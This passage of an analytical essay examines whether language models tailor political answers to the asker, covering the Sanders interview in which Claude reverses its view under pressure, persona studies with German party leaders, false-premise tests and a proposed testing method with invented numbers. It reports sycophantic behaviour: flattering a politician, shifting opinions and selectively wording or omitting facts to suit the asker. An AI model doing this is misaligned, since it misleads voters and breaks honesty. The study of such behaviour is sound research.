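Findings also conflict on which side gets more tailoring. Törnberg and Schimmel found much larger shifts for conservatives, while Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that six of eight models moved further for liberals. But Törnberg and Schimmel measured shifts from a prompt that did not mention the asker, whereas Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured them from a user who claimed to be politically neutral. If models treat an unknown asker as left-leaning, they will give a self-declared neutral user a more central answer, which leaves more room to move left for a liberal and less to move right for a conservative. The same behaviour could then appear as larger shifts for conservatives in the first study and for liberals in the second.

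## When the asker is a politician the model recognises

The invented users in these tests reveal their politics in a sentence or a short conversation. A well-known politician can reveal far more just by giving their name, because the model may have learned years of their speeches and votes. That knowledge helps the model answer a voter's questions about the politician, but it could also help the model tell the politician what they want to hear.

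### Senator Sanders interviews Claude

On 19 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a nine-minute YouTube video of himself questioning Claude about AI and privacy. Claude answered aloud, and Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *Bernie Sanders, “I spoke to AI agent Claude”* (2026) identifies this as its voice mode. RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026) quotes Sanders introducing himself at the start with "Claude, this is Senator Bernie Sanders".

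Sanders asked how much of the information that AI collects is used, and what would surprise Americans about how it is collected. Claude answered that companies track people's browsing, location, purchases and even how long they pause on a web page, then use AI to build detailed profiles. When Sanders asked why, Claude replied, "Money, Senator, it's fundamentally about profit." Sanders later asked how people could trust AI companies with their privacy "when they use people's personal information to make money". According to The Mary Sue, Claude answered, "You really can't."

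Sanders also asked Claude about a moratorium on new AI data centres. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* reproduces the exchange. Claude called the question a tough one and replied that a moratorium would buy time to set up safeguards, but that "the more targeted approach might be stronger", meaning strict rules on collecting and using data.

Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to stop those rules. He said Claude might be right that the rules were the better approach, but they weren't going to happen soon, and he asked again whether a moratorium made sense. Claude answered, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality," and called a moratorium "a pragmatic response".

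Changing one's mind after an objection isn't necessarily sycophantic, and Sanders's objection had some basis. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million for a political committee opposed to strict AI regulation, and Meta set aside tens of millions for its own, according to IBTimes UK. But the objection also applies to a moratorium, which Congress would have to pass despite the same lobbying. A good adviser would have pointed this out. Claude instead conceded more than Sanders's argument justified, telling him that a moratorium would give lawmakers like him "actual leverage".

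### What Claude could have known about Sanders's position

Claude could have used Sanders's position on data centres only if it had learned it. Reddit users identified the model in the video as a version of Sonnet, according to *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back* (Aiello, 2026). If it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, its "reliable" knowledge ended in August 2025 and its training data in January 2026, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic's help page lists only August 2025 for that model, and July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

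| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Limit of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reliable knowledge |
| October 2025 | Sanders publishes a report on AI, jobs and "oligarchs" |
| 16 December 2025 | Sanders endorses a national moratorium on data centres |
| January 2026 | End of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data |
| 19 March 2026 | Sanders publishes the interview |
| 25 March 2026 | Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announce a moratorium bill |

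Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to endorse a national moratorium on data centers (Davidson 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data could not have included this endorsement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's would have included a few weeks of coverage at most. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill six days after the interview (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

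Claude's first answer on the moratorium fits equally well whether Claude didn't know Sanders's position or knew it and disagreed. The dates therefore weaken the idea that Claude was echoing his position on data centres. They don't settle whether it was echoing his broader views, because Sanders has attacked large corporations for decades and any version of Claude will have learned that.

IBTimes UK says that Claude's second answer matched, almost word for word, what Sanders had been arguing in the Senate for months. This is weak evidence that Claude was recalling his position, because Sanders had just made the same argument in the conversation.

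### Asking again as someone else

The day after the video came out, Will Manidis, the founder of an AI company, posted a comparison on X. When the user appeared to be Sanders, Claude answered that it collected data on a huge scale. When the user appeared to be Donald Trump, Claude described the collection as mostly harmless and pointed to Clearview, a facial-recognition company, as the real problem. Gizmodo reported the comparison and took it as a sign that Claude had tailored its answers to Sanders.

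That may be right, but Gizmodo gives no method or number of runs, so the difference could be chance. It also gives no answer to an anonymous asker for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether Claude exaggerated the problem for Sanders or played it down for Trump. Sanders and Trump differ in party, office and known opinions, so even a large, repeatable difference would not show which of these Claude had responded to.

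*Hello Mr. Thompson. I think he’s talking to you* describes a more careful repeat that kept the asker the same. Claude drafted the blog post, and a human, Mike Bailey, reviewed it. They first sent Sanders's questions to Claude in order and let it write its own answers. Claude noted that it couldn't verify who was asking, but it still came to support the moratorium after the point about lobbying. They then gave Claude the exact transcript of the video up to that point and had it write only the next reply, three times with Claude Sonnet 4 and three times with Claude Opus 4. All six replies moved towards a moratorium, and none used the word "naive".

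The post concludes that the change of position was authentic and that the dramatic wording had been "shaped". Six runs support the first claim better than the second. If Claude used "naive" in 39% of such replies, six in a row would still lack the word about one time in twenty. The runs also used older models than those in the table, without the voice app's instructions. Claude changed its position consistently, which shows that the objection can move it when the person objecting claims to be a senator. The runs can't show whether the objection would work as well for anyone else, because Bailey and Claude never changed the name.

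Techdirt's writer changed the questions instead, telling Claude that he was writing an article about how silly the interview was and then asking whether Sanders's questions had produced the alarming answers. Claude replied, "Almost certainly, yes," and went on to defend Anthropic's business model. The writer says he had primed Claude, and he presents the exchange as a demonstration of how easily it follows its questioner, not as evidence about privacy.

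The same doubt applies to the original video. Aiello reports that some Reddit users wondered whether Sanders's team had given Claude instructions before filming. Repeating the exchange from an empty conversation cannot rule this out.

### Which explanation fits which answer

Claude might have tailored its answers to Sanders's known positions, or only to his side of politics. It might have followed the lead of his questions, or given answers that were accurate regardless of who was asking. These explanations can all be partly true, and each fits some parts of the interview better than others.

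The reversal on the moratorium is the easiest to explain. Claude had Sanders's name from the first sentence, yet its first answer favoured another policy. Sanders added an argument and some pressure before the next answer, so the name alone can't explain the change. The name might still have made Claude readier to give in, but testing that would require repeating the exchange with an anonymous user who makes the same objection.

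Accuracy partly explains what Claude told Bernie Sanders about privacy, and a model could give such an answer to anyone. In *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier described Claude as "actually pretty good on the issues". The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI* was less favourable, mainly because most of what Claude described had been public knowledge before chatbots existed.

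But Claude also told Sanders that AI companies' business model "depends on extracting value from your personal data". Techdirt objects that this describes data brokers and advertising companies, whereas Anthropic sells subscriptions and access to its models. Sanders's question had assumed that AI companies make money from personal information, and Claude repeated that assumption even though it was wrong about Claude's own maker. The leading question therefore explains this answer better than accuracy does.

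If the difference Manidis found is real and he asked the same question both times, neither accuracy nor leading questions can explain it. How much data a company collects does not depend on who asks. Both answers might be true, as with the two accounts of Thune's votes, but Claude would still have chosen the emphasis to suit the asker.

Claude could have fitted its answers to Sanders without using his record on AI. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, the words "As a conservative Republican" were enough to shift six models towards Republican answers, with no name and no hint about the issue. Sanders didn't mention a party, so Claude would have had to know his politics already, but knowing that he is a left-wing senator would have been enough.

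A better test would keep the wording of the question exactly the same and change only the asker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a control of this kind. They ask a model the same question with no description of the user, with a description that matches the user, and with a description of someone as different from the user as possible. If the mismatched description has the same effect as the matching one, the model is responding to the presence of a description rather than to its content.

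For the interview, the mismatched asker could be Ted Cruz, who championed the ban on state AI laws. If Claude gave in to a "Senator Cruz" who demanded a moratorium as readily as it did to Sanders, it would be responding to the conversation rather than the politician's record. Hawley, who broke with his party on the GENIUS Act, could help to show whether Claude responds to a politician's party or to his own position. If Claude criticised the act to Hawley and praised it to an invented Republican senator, it would be using what it knew about Hawley himself.

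Results from repeating the interview with newer models are becoming harder to interpret, because the models' training data may include Sanders's bill and the articles that mocked Claude for agreeing with him.

### Posing as German party leaders

Batzner and colleagues tested real politicians' names more systematically. They used the leaders of six party groups in the German parliament of 2021–2025, including Friedrich Merz of the CDU/CSU, Rolf Mützenich of the SPD and Alice Weidel of the AfD. They chose leading politicians because their names are likely to appear in the training data.

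One version of the prompt began, in German, "Hello, I am" and gave the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education. The other began "You are" and gave the same details, adding that the person was a member of parliament. The model then gave its own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat statements. Its alignment score with a party is the average match between its answers and the party's, from 0 to 100, with half points for statements where only one of the two was neutral.

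The first column of the table shows how much the score for the CDU/CSU rose when the prompt named that party's leader. The second shows how often a model's answers earned half a point against the CDU/CSU when the prompt named nobody.

| Model | Rise in alignment with the CDU/CSU | Half-point answers without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | over 24% | 35% |
| Command R+ | over 12% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | just over 2% | 78% |

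The paper gives the rises as percentages, but they are probably points on the 100-point scale. In a 2024 version of the study, Batzner and colleagues reported that giving GPT-3.5 Merz's details raised its alignment with the CDU/CSU by 8.7 points.

The second column comes from comparing two ways of scoring. Batzner and colleagues also scored the answers with no half points, and the difference between the two scores is half the share of half-point answers:

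$$h = 2\,(A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{exact}})$$

For Claude 3 Sonnet the scores were 53.6 and 14.8, so $h$ is about 78%. Parties rarely choose "neutral", so Claude must have chosen it in most of these cases. Its small rise may therefore reflect how seldom it took a side more than how it treats a conservative politician. If it moved towards Merz only on the few statements where it took a side, the average would hardly change, just as counting refusals as neutral hid most of the movement in the tests on abortion.

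The pattern across parties suggests that the models shifted their answers generally to the right or left more than they recalled exact positions. With the CDU/CSU leader in the prompt, agreement with the FDP and the AfD also rose, while agreement with the SPD, the Greens and the Left fell. With Weidel in the prompt, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet still agreed more with the CDU/CSU and the FDP than with the AfD. A model that copied the AfD's replies from memory would have agreed with the AfD most.

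Even a chatbot built to play Weidel aligned poorly with her party's replies. The most popular one on Character.ai, a service where people create and talk to such characters, scored 58%. Answering "neutral" to everything would score at least 50% under the same scoring rule.

None of this isolates the effect of a name, because every prompt also stated the party. "I am a member of the CDU" might have changed GPT-4o's answers just as much. When models predicted votes in the European Parliament, adding the party improved their predictions more than the name had. The experiment also compared answers with the party's positions, not the politician's, so it could not show whether a model knew where Merz disagreed with the CDU/CSU. To measure what the name adds, the researchers would need prompts with the name alone, with the party alone, and with the name and the wrong party.

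### Steerability or sycophancy

Batzner and colleagues expected a model to keep its own lean and adapt only partly after an "I am" prompt, but to take on the role completely after a "You are" prompt. The answers to the two prompts were hardly distinguishable, and in both cases the model kept part of its original lean. The 2024 version of the study reports that the "You are" prediction failed. The final paper counts the same pattern as support for it, which is hard to reconcile with a prediction of complete adaptation.

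Batzner and colleagues use this similarity to argue against the word "sycophancy". Sycophancy means flattering someone, and only the "I am" prompt presents the user as a politician who might enjoy it. If the answers shifted to please Merz, a prompt that has the model play Merz should have a different effect. It doesn't, so the simplest explanation is that a model shifts towards whatever persona its prompt contains, whether that persona belongs to the user or to the model. The researchers call this persona-based steerability and define it by the shift alone. They add that this kind of test can't measure a model's intent or how people perceive its answers.

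The argument is a sound warning about what the experiment measured, but a weaker explanation of why the answers changed, because two prompts can have equal effects for different reasons. A model might role-play as Merz in one case because the user told it to, and agree with Merz in the other because its training rewarded agreement.

The models may also have taken the "I am" prompt as a request for role-play, because it went straight from the introduction to an instruction to fill in a questionnaire. A person who got a note from Merz with a blank questionnaire attached might well fill it in on Merz's behalf. If the models did the same, the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a politician who asks a question and wants the model's own answer.

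Fu and colleagues designed a way to distinguish adapting to the asker from playing a role. They gave the model a political persona and varied the user's politics separately, so that the two could conflict. In the German test, a model told to be Weidel would answer a user who says "I am Rolf Mützenich". If its answers were closer to the SPD's positions than those it gives an anonymous user, it would be adapting to the asker, because its own role had not changed.

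Other researchers still use the word "sycophancy", which Batzner and colleagues want to drop. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 models on environmental attitudes and tested some of them with both "You are" and "I am" prompts, using roles such as chief financial officer and environmental campaigner. They call the shift after "You are" persona sensitivity and the shift after "I am" sycophancy sensitivity, and they report that models mirrored the positions users claimed for themselves.

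They also measure how far apart the two kinds of answer are. For each prompt, they average a model's answers of each kind over all the roles and take the distance between the two averages. A small distance is meant to show that the model does not distinguish its own role from the user's. But opposite shifts cancel out in an average. A model could shift its answers a long way in opposite directions when playing the financial officer and the campaigner, and only slightly when talking to them, and the two averages would still be close.

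One reply to Batzner and colleagues is that the name doesn't matter, because the asker gets a tailored answer whatever the cause. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) takes roughly this view. A model that read "I am a Republican" before a question about healthcare described the party's opposition to the Affordable Care Act, while a different prompt produced a list of six disputes, including drug prices and Medicaid. According to the study, such changes may not be "intentional", but they can still alter the meaning of an answer.

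This reply is right for someone who wants information. A voter who hears only half of the disputes over healthcare is just as poorly informed whether or not the omission was flattery. The reply also holds outside questionnaires. Timoneda's users made small talk before asking for an opinion, so the request could hardly be mistaken for role-play, and GPT-5.5's answers still moved towards the users' views.

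However, what to expect and what to change depend on the cause. If "I am Merz" changes the answers only because the model treats it as a cue to speak as Merz, a clear instruction to answer as itself should remove the effect, and a politician who simply asks a question should see little of it. If the effect comes from training that rewarded agreement, it should remain despite that instruction, and developers would have to change the training. A shift in the alignment score also doesn't show that the answers got worse, since these are questions of opinion.

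The people who most needed to know whether Claude had tailored its answers to Sanders were the video's viewers. The caption told them that what an "AI agent" had said about the dangers of AI was "shocking", and the video had about 2.6 million views when Aiello wrote about it. Viewers could see the objection that led Claude to give its second answer on the moratorium, but not how Claude would have answered someone else who made the same objection.

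## Whether tailoring reaches reports of what a politician said

Whether the US should pause building data centres is a matter of opinion, so Claude could change its answer to Sanders without getting a fact wrong. But senators' votes are recorded, and anyone can check them.

A chatbot could still tailor its report of a vote in three ways, and a test of accuracy would catch only the first. It could state a false position, for example by telling a critic of cryptocurrency that Thune voted against the GENIUS Act in June. It could mention only his no vote in May and leave out his yes vote in June. Or it could report both votes but choose words that suit the asker, such as "Thune championed the bill" for a supporter and "Thune rammed the bill through" for a critic.

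No study seems to have tested this directly by asking the same question about a politician's record, changing only the asker's politics, and scoring the answers for accuracy. Two experiments changed the asker's party but measured only how much the answers differed. Several others measured accuracy but changed what the asker claimed instead of the asker's politics.

### The same question from a Democrat and a Republican

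*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* asked 12 models about Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions were about a candidate's voting record or position on an issue, and some versions of the questions began "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican". The researchers turned the answers into embeddings and measured the distances between them. GPT-4o answered Democrats and Republicans differently from each other and from every other group. For most models, answers about the candidates also varied more with the asker than answers about how the election works did.

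An embedding doesn't show whether either answer was wrong. One of the questions about candidates also asked which was "most likeable". The answers printed in the paper suggest a difference in wording. When a Democrat asked about healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that Democrats want "affordability" and Republicans favour "market-based solutions". When a Republican asked, it listed "lowering costs" among Republicans' priorities. Both descriptions are defensible, but each attributes the attractive goal of cheaper care to the asker's party. This one pair of answers illustrates such tailoring but doesn't show how common it is.

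Zhang and Xiao gave three models the same web pages and the same 109 questions about the 2024 candidates, and changed only a description of the voter. Of the questions, 51 were about the candidates' positions. They then divided the words of each sentence among the parties it mentioned and calculated the Democrats' share of the words.

| Description of the voter | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
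|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 50.1% | 56.0% |
| Democrat | 61.1% | 54.3% | 57.8% |
| Independent | 56.8% | 53.3% | 56.9% |
| Republican | 49.5% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 11.6 points for GPT-4o mini and about 3 points for the other two models. Repeating the runs unchanged moved the average share by less than 0.6 points, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

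The models therefore gave more space to the asker's own party. They could have done so by leaving out information about the other party, but the measure counts praise and criticism alike, so a Republican who read less about Harris may have missed praise or criticism of her. An answer that names no party also scores zero. GPT-5 mini often refused to compare the candidates, and its Democratic share was higher for every kind of voter described than when the prompt described no one. It may have refused less often when the prompt included a description.

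The effect almost disappeared when the description only hinted at the voter's politics. Zhang and Xiao wrote profiles typical of left-leaning and right-leaning voters, with details such as how religious they were. The two profiles produced shares within one point of each other in all three models.

### Questions that assume a false position

A person's question can also contain a false position without stating the person's own politics. For *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) took German parties' Wahl-O-Mat replies for the 2024 European election and wrote 882 questions that assumed the opposite. One question was whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which the CDU/CSU does not want to do.

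GPT-4o went along with the false position in 41.4% of its answers and rejected it in 38.1%. The rest were too vague to classify. Two much smaller models rejected it less often, Llama 3 8B in 20.7% of answers and Mistral 7B in 10.4%.

To find out how much of this was due to ignorance, the researchers also asked each model directly about every position six times. Where GPT-4o got at most one of the six right, it accepted the false premise on all three attempts for 85% of the loaded questions. That share fell to 41% where it got two or three right and 31% where it got four or five right. Even where it got all six right, it rejected the premise every time for only 53% of the questions.

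Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to the way people avoid disagreeing so as not to embarrass each other. But a general tendency to answer yes would produce some of the same results. On the direct questions, where the asker expressed no view, GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% of the time when it was no.

The plausibility of the premise also matters. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), the same team used absurd premises about party leaders, such as that the AfD's Tino Chrupalla had given a language course at the CDU's conference. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these. In one reply it explained that leading politicians rarely speak at a rival party's conference, a reason that requires no memory of the event. This kind of reasoning would not help with "Why did Hawley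 vote for the GENIUS Act?", because the premise, though false, is what one would expect of a Republican.

### When the asker believes the wrong answer

Larger experiments on other subjects give a better idea of how often a stated belief changes a factual answer. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches. They asked each question without a stated belief, then with "I think the answer is Yes" and with "I think the answer is No". The models could reply yes, no or uncertain.

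The table gives the share of correct answers. The last column is the difference in that share between an asker who believes the right answer and one who believes the wrong one.

| Model | No stated belief | Wrong belief | Right belief | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 53.3% | 51.7% | 57.0% | 5.3 |
| Qwen-Plus, with reasoning | 61.3% | 56.1% | 71.0% | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.5% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 0.7 |
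| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.7% | 54.8% | 63.9% | 9.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 44.3% | 42.1% | 52.7% | 10.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, with reasoning | 62.8% | 63.0% | 73.1% | 10.1 |

DeepSeek without reasoning was almost as inaccurate when the asker believed the right answer as when the asker believed a wrong one. The paper's headline figures make it look the most easily swayed, because 12.1% of its correct answers became wrong after the asker stated a wrong belief. But little of that 12.1% can be agreement with the asker, and much of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

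Answers that began as "uncertain" were much easier to change. With reasoning on, 56.1% of Qwen's uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the asker's wrong answer. Qwen was uncertain about only 9.5% of the questions, so these changes affected about 5% of all its answers. The uncertain share would probably be larger for questions about little-known politicians. *When to Trust Context* (2025) reports a similar pattern for false statements placed in a prompt. Models accepted these statements over 70% of the time when they knew the fact poorly or not at all, but if they knew it well, they soon rejected the statements as these moved further from it.

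Other tests have produced higher and lower rates. Models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025). *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. The rates depend heavily on the models and the difficulty of the questions, so none of them is an estimate of how often models would agree with a user who is wrong about a politician's vote.

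### A claim from the asker and a label for the asker

These experiments mostly test how models respond to what the asker claims. Whether they are also evidence of how models respond to an asker who only mentions a party depends on why models go along with the claims.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. They took exam-style questions that four recent models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it was attributed to a credible source, such as an expert, than when it was attributed to the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference, though it should have mattered if sycophancy were mainly approval-seeking.

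An unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But on this account a party label should have little effect on a factual report, because "I am a Republican" contains no information about how Thune voted, whereas "Thune voted against it, didn't he?" contains a little. *When Truth Is Overridden* offers some support, since describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points. That result concerns expertise rather than politics, though, and a label can affect which facts a model selects even if it doesn't affect what the model reports as true.

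The same account implies that the problem is harder to fix. Shapira and colleagues found that, across a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A model like Opus 5 would be harder to mislead about Thune's vote but also harder to correct. In two small open models, zeroing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections.

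Instructions have a similar drawback. Liu and colleagues told the models not to accommodate the user unless the claim was true. For Qwen with reasoning, the difference between the two askers fell from 14.9 points to 1.1, partly because the model made less use of users' correct beliefs. For Doubao with reasoning, the difference rose slightly, from 10.1 points to 11.0.

### Where tailoring should be greatest

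Models probably tailor their reports of a politician's record less than they tailor opinions. A rater or an automatic check can mark a false report of a vote as wrong during training, and five of the six systems that Timoneda tested kept the same position on climate change whoever was asking. It is also often unclear which false answer would please the person asking. A liberal might like to hear that a Republican senator backed gun control, or might prefer to hear that the senator blocked it.

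These reasons apply mainly to false statements about facts the model knows. Few raters would notice that an answer about Thune had left out one of his two votes. Fu and colleagues had their judging models check for such omissions separately from an answer's lean. *A Rational Analysis* models sycophancy as a sampling problem, which fits this case well, because someone who takes the facts in an incomplete answer as a fair sample of Thune's record will draw the wrong conclusion even if each fact is true.

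Weak recall creates an opening for false statements as well. Suppose three things influence a model's answer about a vote: what it recalls, a guess from the senator's party, and a pull towards the answer it associates with the asker. Let $r$, $p$ and $a$ be their strengths, measured as changes in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. For a senator who voted with the party, recall and the party guess both point to the truth, so their combined strength $x$ is $r + p$. For a dissenter they conflict, and $x$ is $r - p$. If one asker pulls towards the truth and another pulls equally hard away from it, the difference in accuracy between them is

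$$\sigma(x + a) - \sigma(x - a)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that turns log odds into a probability. The table uses invented values, with $p = 2$, which makes the party guess worth odds of about 7 to 1, and $a = 1$.

| Strength of recall ($r$) | Voted with the party | Dissented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 22 points | 22 points |
| 2 | 4 points | 46 points |
| 4 | 1 point | 22 points |
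| 6 | 0 points | 4 points |

For senators who vote with their party, tailoring should be greatest when the model recalls nothing about their position, and should soon disappear as recall improves. For dissenters, it should peak when recall of the position is as strong as the guess based on party, because a small push can then decide the answer. If the model recalls nothing about either senator, a dissenter should be no more subject to tailoring than a loyalist. Tailoring should therefore be greatest for little-known politicians and for those who break with their party, especially when the model partly recalls the break. The results on uncertain answers and weakly known positions support the prediction about recall, but the prediction about dissenters is untested.

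### A worked test with invented numbers

In an invented example, two Republican senators voted on a gun-control bill that most Republicans opposed. Senator Alder voted no with the party, and Senator Birch voted yes. A tester asks a language model how each senator voted, 400 times as a liberal, 400 times as a conservative and 400 times without revealing anything about themselves. Knowledge is the model's accuracy when the asker is unidentified, and tailoring is its accuracy for the liberal minus its accuracy for the conservative. The percentages below are also invented.

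| Model's behaviour | Senator | Unidentified | Liberal | Conservative | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the votes | Alder | 96% | 97% | 96% | +1 |
| | Birch | 94% | 95% | 94% | +1 |
| Guesses at random | Alder | 50% | 51% | 49% | +2 |
| | Birch | 51% | 49% | 50% | −1 |
| Guesses by party | Alder | 96% | 95% | 97% | −2 |
| | Birch | 4% | 5% | 4% | +1 |
| Knows, but fits the answer to the asker | Alder | 95% | 74% | 98% | −24 |
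| | Birch | 93% | 97% | 71% | +26 |
| Guesses by party and by asker | Alder | 95% | 55% | 98% | −43 |
| | Birch | 5% | 46% | 3% | +43 |

As with Hawley and Paul, answers about the dissenter, here Birch, distinguish the two models that know the votes from the two that guess by party. Random guessing and guessing by party both average about 50% accuracy over the two senators, but only a model that guesses by party is nearly always wrong about Birch and nearly always right about the other senator.

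The last two models both shift their answers towards what each asker might like to hear. The one that knows the votes is sycophantic, because the shift lowers its accuracy across the two senators from 94% to about 85%. The one that guesses stays at about 50%, since the liberal gets more wrong answers about Alder but more right ones about Birch. Supplying the voting record might be enough to fix the model that guesses, but not the one that already knows the votes.

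Averaging the tailoring scores over the two senators would hide all this, because −24 and +26 nearly cancel. A tester should keep the senators' scores separate or count how often each asker hears "voted yes". With the model that has learned the votes but fits its answers to the asker, the liberal hears it 24 points more often about Alder and 26 points more often about Birch.

The number of runs needed to detect a gap between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ is roughly

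$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

for each asker. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. A ten-point gap takes about 390 runs per asker if the accuracies are 55% and 45%, and about 140 if they are 95% and 85%. With ten runs per asker, only a gap of more than 50 points would show up reliably.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. In the election study, answers from different days were highly correlated and sometimes identical, so repeating a question may add little information. Even 400 independent runs on one vote would not show how the model reports other votes. To learn about its reports in general, it is better to have both askers ask about many votes. If they get different answers on a fifth of the votes, about 155 votes are enough to detect a ten-point gap in how often they are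 told "voted yes".

The prompt for the unidentified asker should also contain an irrelevant personal detail, because personal information of any kind might change the answers. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of which news sources AI agents cite, uses a stored note that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk.

Omissions and wording need their own scores. For Thune, a grader could check whether each answer mentions the no vote in May, the reason for it and the yes vote in June. Other graders, who don't know who asked, could rate how favourable each answer sounds.

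The answers from the election study are public, so researchers could score some of them this way without running new conversations. But they concern three of the most famous politicians in the world, whose positions a model should recall well, so tailoring should be least likely in these answers.
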